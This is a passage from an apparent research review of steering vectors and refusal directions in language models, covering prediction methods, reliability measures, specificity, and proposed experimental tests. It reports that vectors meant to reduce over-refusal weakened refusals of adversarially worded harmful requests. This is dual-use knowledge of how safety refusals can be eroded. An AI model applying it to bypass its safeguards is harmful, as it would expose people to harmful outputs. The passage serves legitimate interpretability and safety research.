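Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about refusal in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They also steered models with vectors for other traits, and measured how often the models then gave unsafe answers. In five of six models, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on safety, but in the smallest model it explained almost none. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction also reduced the vector's effect on safety, which is evidence that the component was at least partly responsible.

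The two studies may disagree because they measured refusal on different prompts. Li and colleagues used harmful requests, where the refusal rate can change a lot. Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets of prompts, only one of which contained borderline-harmful requests, and steering can hardly change the refusal rate on requests such as fixing code. The refusal directions probably differed too. Li and colleagues chose theirs for its effect on refusal, while Ong and colleagues seem to have used their ordinary vector for strictness about refusals. A direction chosen because it controls refusal should be a better predictor than one derived only from a relevant contrast.

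Ong and colleagues had more success when they estimated what the layers do to a vector. They fitted a matrix W that predicts later activations from earlier ones on unsteered text, and trained a linear classifier with weights p to recognise each behaviour in the later layer. For a steering vector v, their forecast is:

predicted effect = (Wv) · p

The method got the direction right for 68 to 78% of the effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A vector's effect thus depends on how the model transforms it, which its angle to r at one layer doesn't show.

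### When steering works at all

Refusal is one of the easier behaviours to steer. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors for 36 other behaviours and attitudes in Llama 2 7B Chat, using multiple-choice questions. On average the vectors worked, but on about a third of the questions they moved the model the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

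Two properties of the training data predicted which vectors would be reliable. One is how well the individual differences agree. Each training question i gives a difference dᵢ between the activations for two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The steering vector s is the average of these differences, and their agreement is:

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, s)

The average difference alone doesn't show how well it matches the difference for each question. Suppose two questions give the differences (10, 2) and (10, −2). Their average is (10, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. If the differences are instead (2, 10) and (2, −10), their average is (2, 0), which points in the same direction as before, but each has a similarity of only 0.20 with it, so the average describes neither question well.

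The other property is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the vector, relative to their spread:

d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / σ

Here m₊ and m₋ are the groups' average positions, and σ is the typical spread within a group. If the averages are 8 apart, d′ is 4 when the spread is 2. When the spread is 8, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Vectors with high agreement and well-separated groups had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way.

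Reliable steering is some evidence that the examples share a coherent direction, but it doesn't show that the direction is unique. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats. The vectors worked about equally well, although some pairs had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) extends this work and attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way than a straight vector can capture. That is plausible, but low agreement could also come from a dataset that mixes several behaviours, each with its own straight direction. Refusals given for different reasons might be such a mixture.

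### What a success rate can hide

Even a reliable vector may change more than its success rate suggests. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish efficacy, which is whether steering changes the intended behaviour, from specificity, which is whether it leaves everything else alone. They check specificity in three ways:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
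- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. When steering reduces over-refusal, for example, the model should still refuse harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unusual or adversarial prompts.

Researchers applied five steering methods to four chat models with up to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal. By the usual standards, most of the methods worked. In Llama 3.2 3B, a difference-in-means vector raised the share of requests answered, among those that should not be refused, from 68% to about 100%. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but safety on plainly harmful requests fell by 8 percentage points. In most other cases, safety changed little.

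All five steering methods made all four models less safe under adversarial prompts, even though Goyal and Daumé had designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests. They found that adversarial wording moves the activations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer borderline requests can then also make it answer harmful requests worded this way.

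General abilities can also decline while the success rate rises. One of the methods raised Qwen 2.5 7B's answer rate on wrongly refused requests by 4 percentage points but lowered its score on a general-knowledge test by 29 points.

A vector that reduces over-refusal and leaves refusals of ordinary harmful requests intact does not necessarily act on a separate representation of over-refusal. The results on adversarial prompts show that the vector may also have weakened something that justified refusals depend on.

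### Tests that would support a stronger claim

To show that a model normally uses a direction, researchers should move activations only as far as real prompts do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* originally pushed Gemma's activations by 6 to 25 times their length, and the model refused up to 87% of the questions it had answered wrongly. With pushes shorter than the activation, this fell to 30 or 40%, and the opposite push removed at most 4 of 30 refusals. In Qwen, refusals were easier to remove than to induce. A push of 0.3 times the activation's length induced refusal on only 13% of questions, while the opposite push cut refusals from 100% to 40%. Pushes strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything or nothing would hide both asymmetries.

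Patching between real prompts avoids having to choose a strength. To give a prompt with activation x the refusal component of another prompt with activation y, a researcher would compute:

x′ = x + ((y − x) · r̂) r̂

Both components then come from real prompts. The combination may still be unnatural, as in the example of the circle, so the two prompts should be as similar as possible, ideally differing by a single word. The researcher could also apply Liu and Chen's check by keeping the activity of later neurons within the ranges seen in ordinary refusals. If the patched model still refuses, activity outside those ranges can't be the reason.

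Matched random and shuffled-label vectors would show how much of the effect is specific to r. Another useful control, when inducing refusal, is to force the opening words of the reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* made Qwen begin its replies with a typical refusal phrase without changing any activations. About a third of the replies became full refusals, roughly the same share as with steering, so the vector seems to have done little more than set the first word. If a safety vector produced more refusals than forcing the same opening words did, that would be evidence that it changes something beyond the wording.

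The most demanding test is to predict refusals on new prompts. If a model refuses whenever a prompt's position along r exceeds some threshold t, a prompt at position p should need a push of t − p before the model refuses it. If t is 7, a prompt at 3 should need a push of 4, and a prompt at 6 a push of 1. Researchers could estimate t from one set of prompts and predict the push for each prompt in another set, including kinds of request not used to find r. Accurate predictions would be strong evidence that the model uses the direction. To show that refusal is located there, the same predictions would have to fail for other directions and layers.
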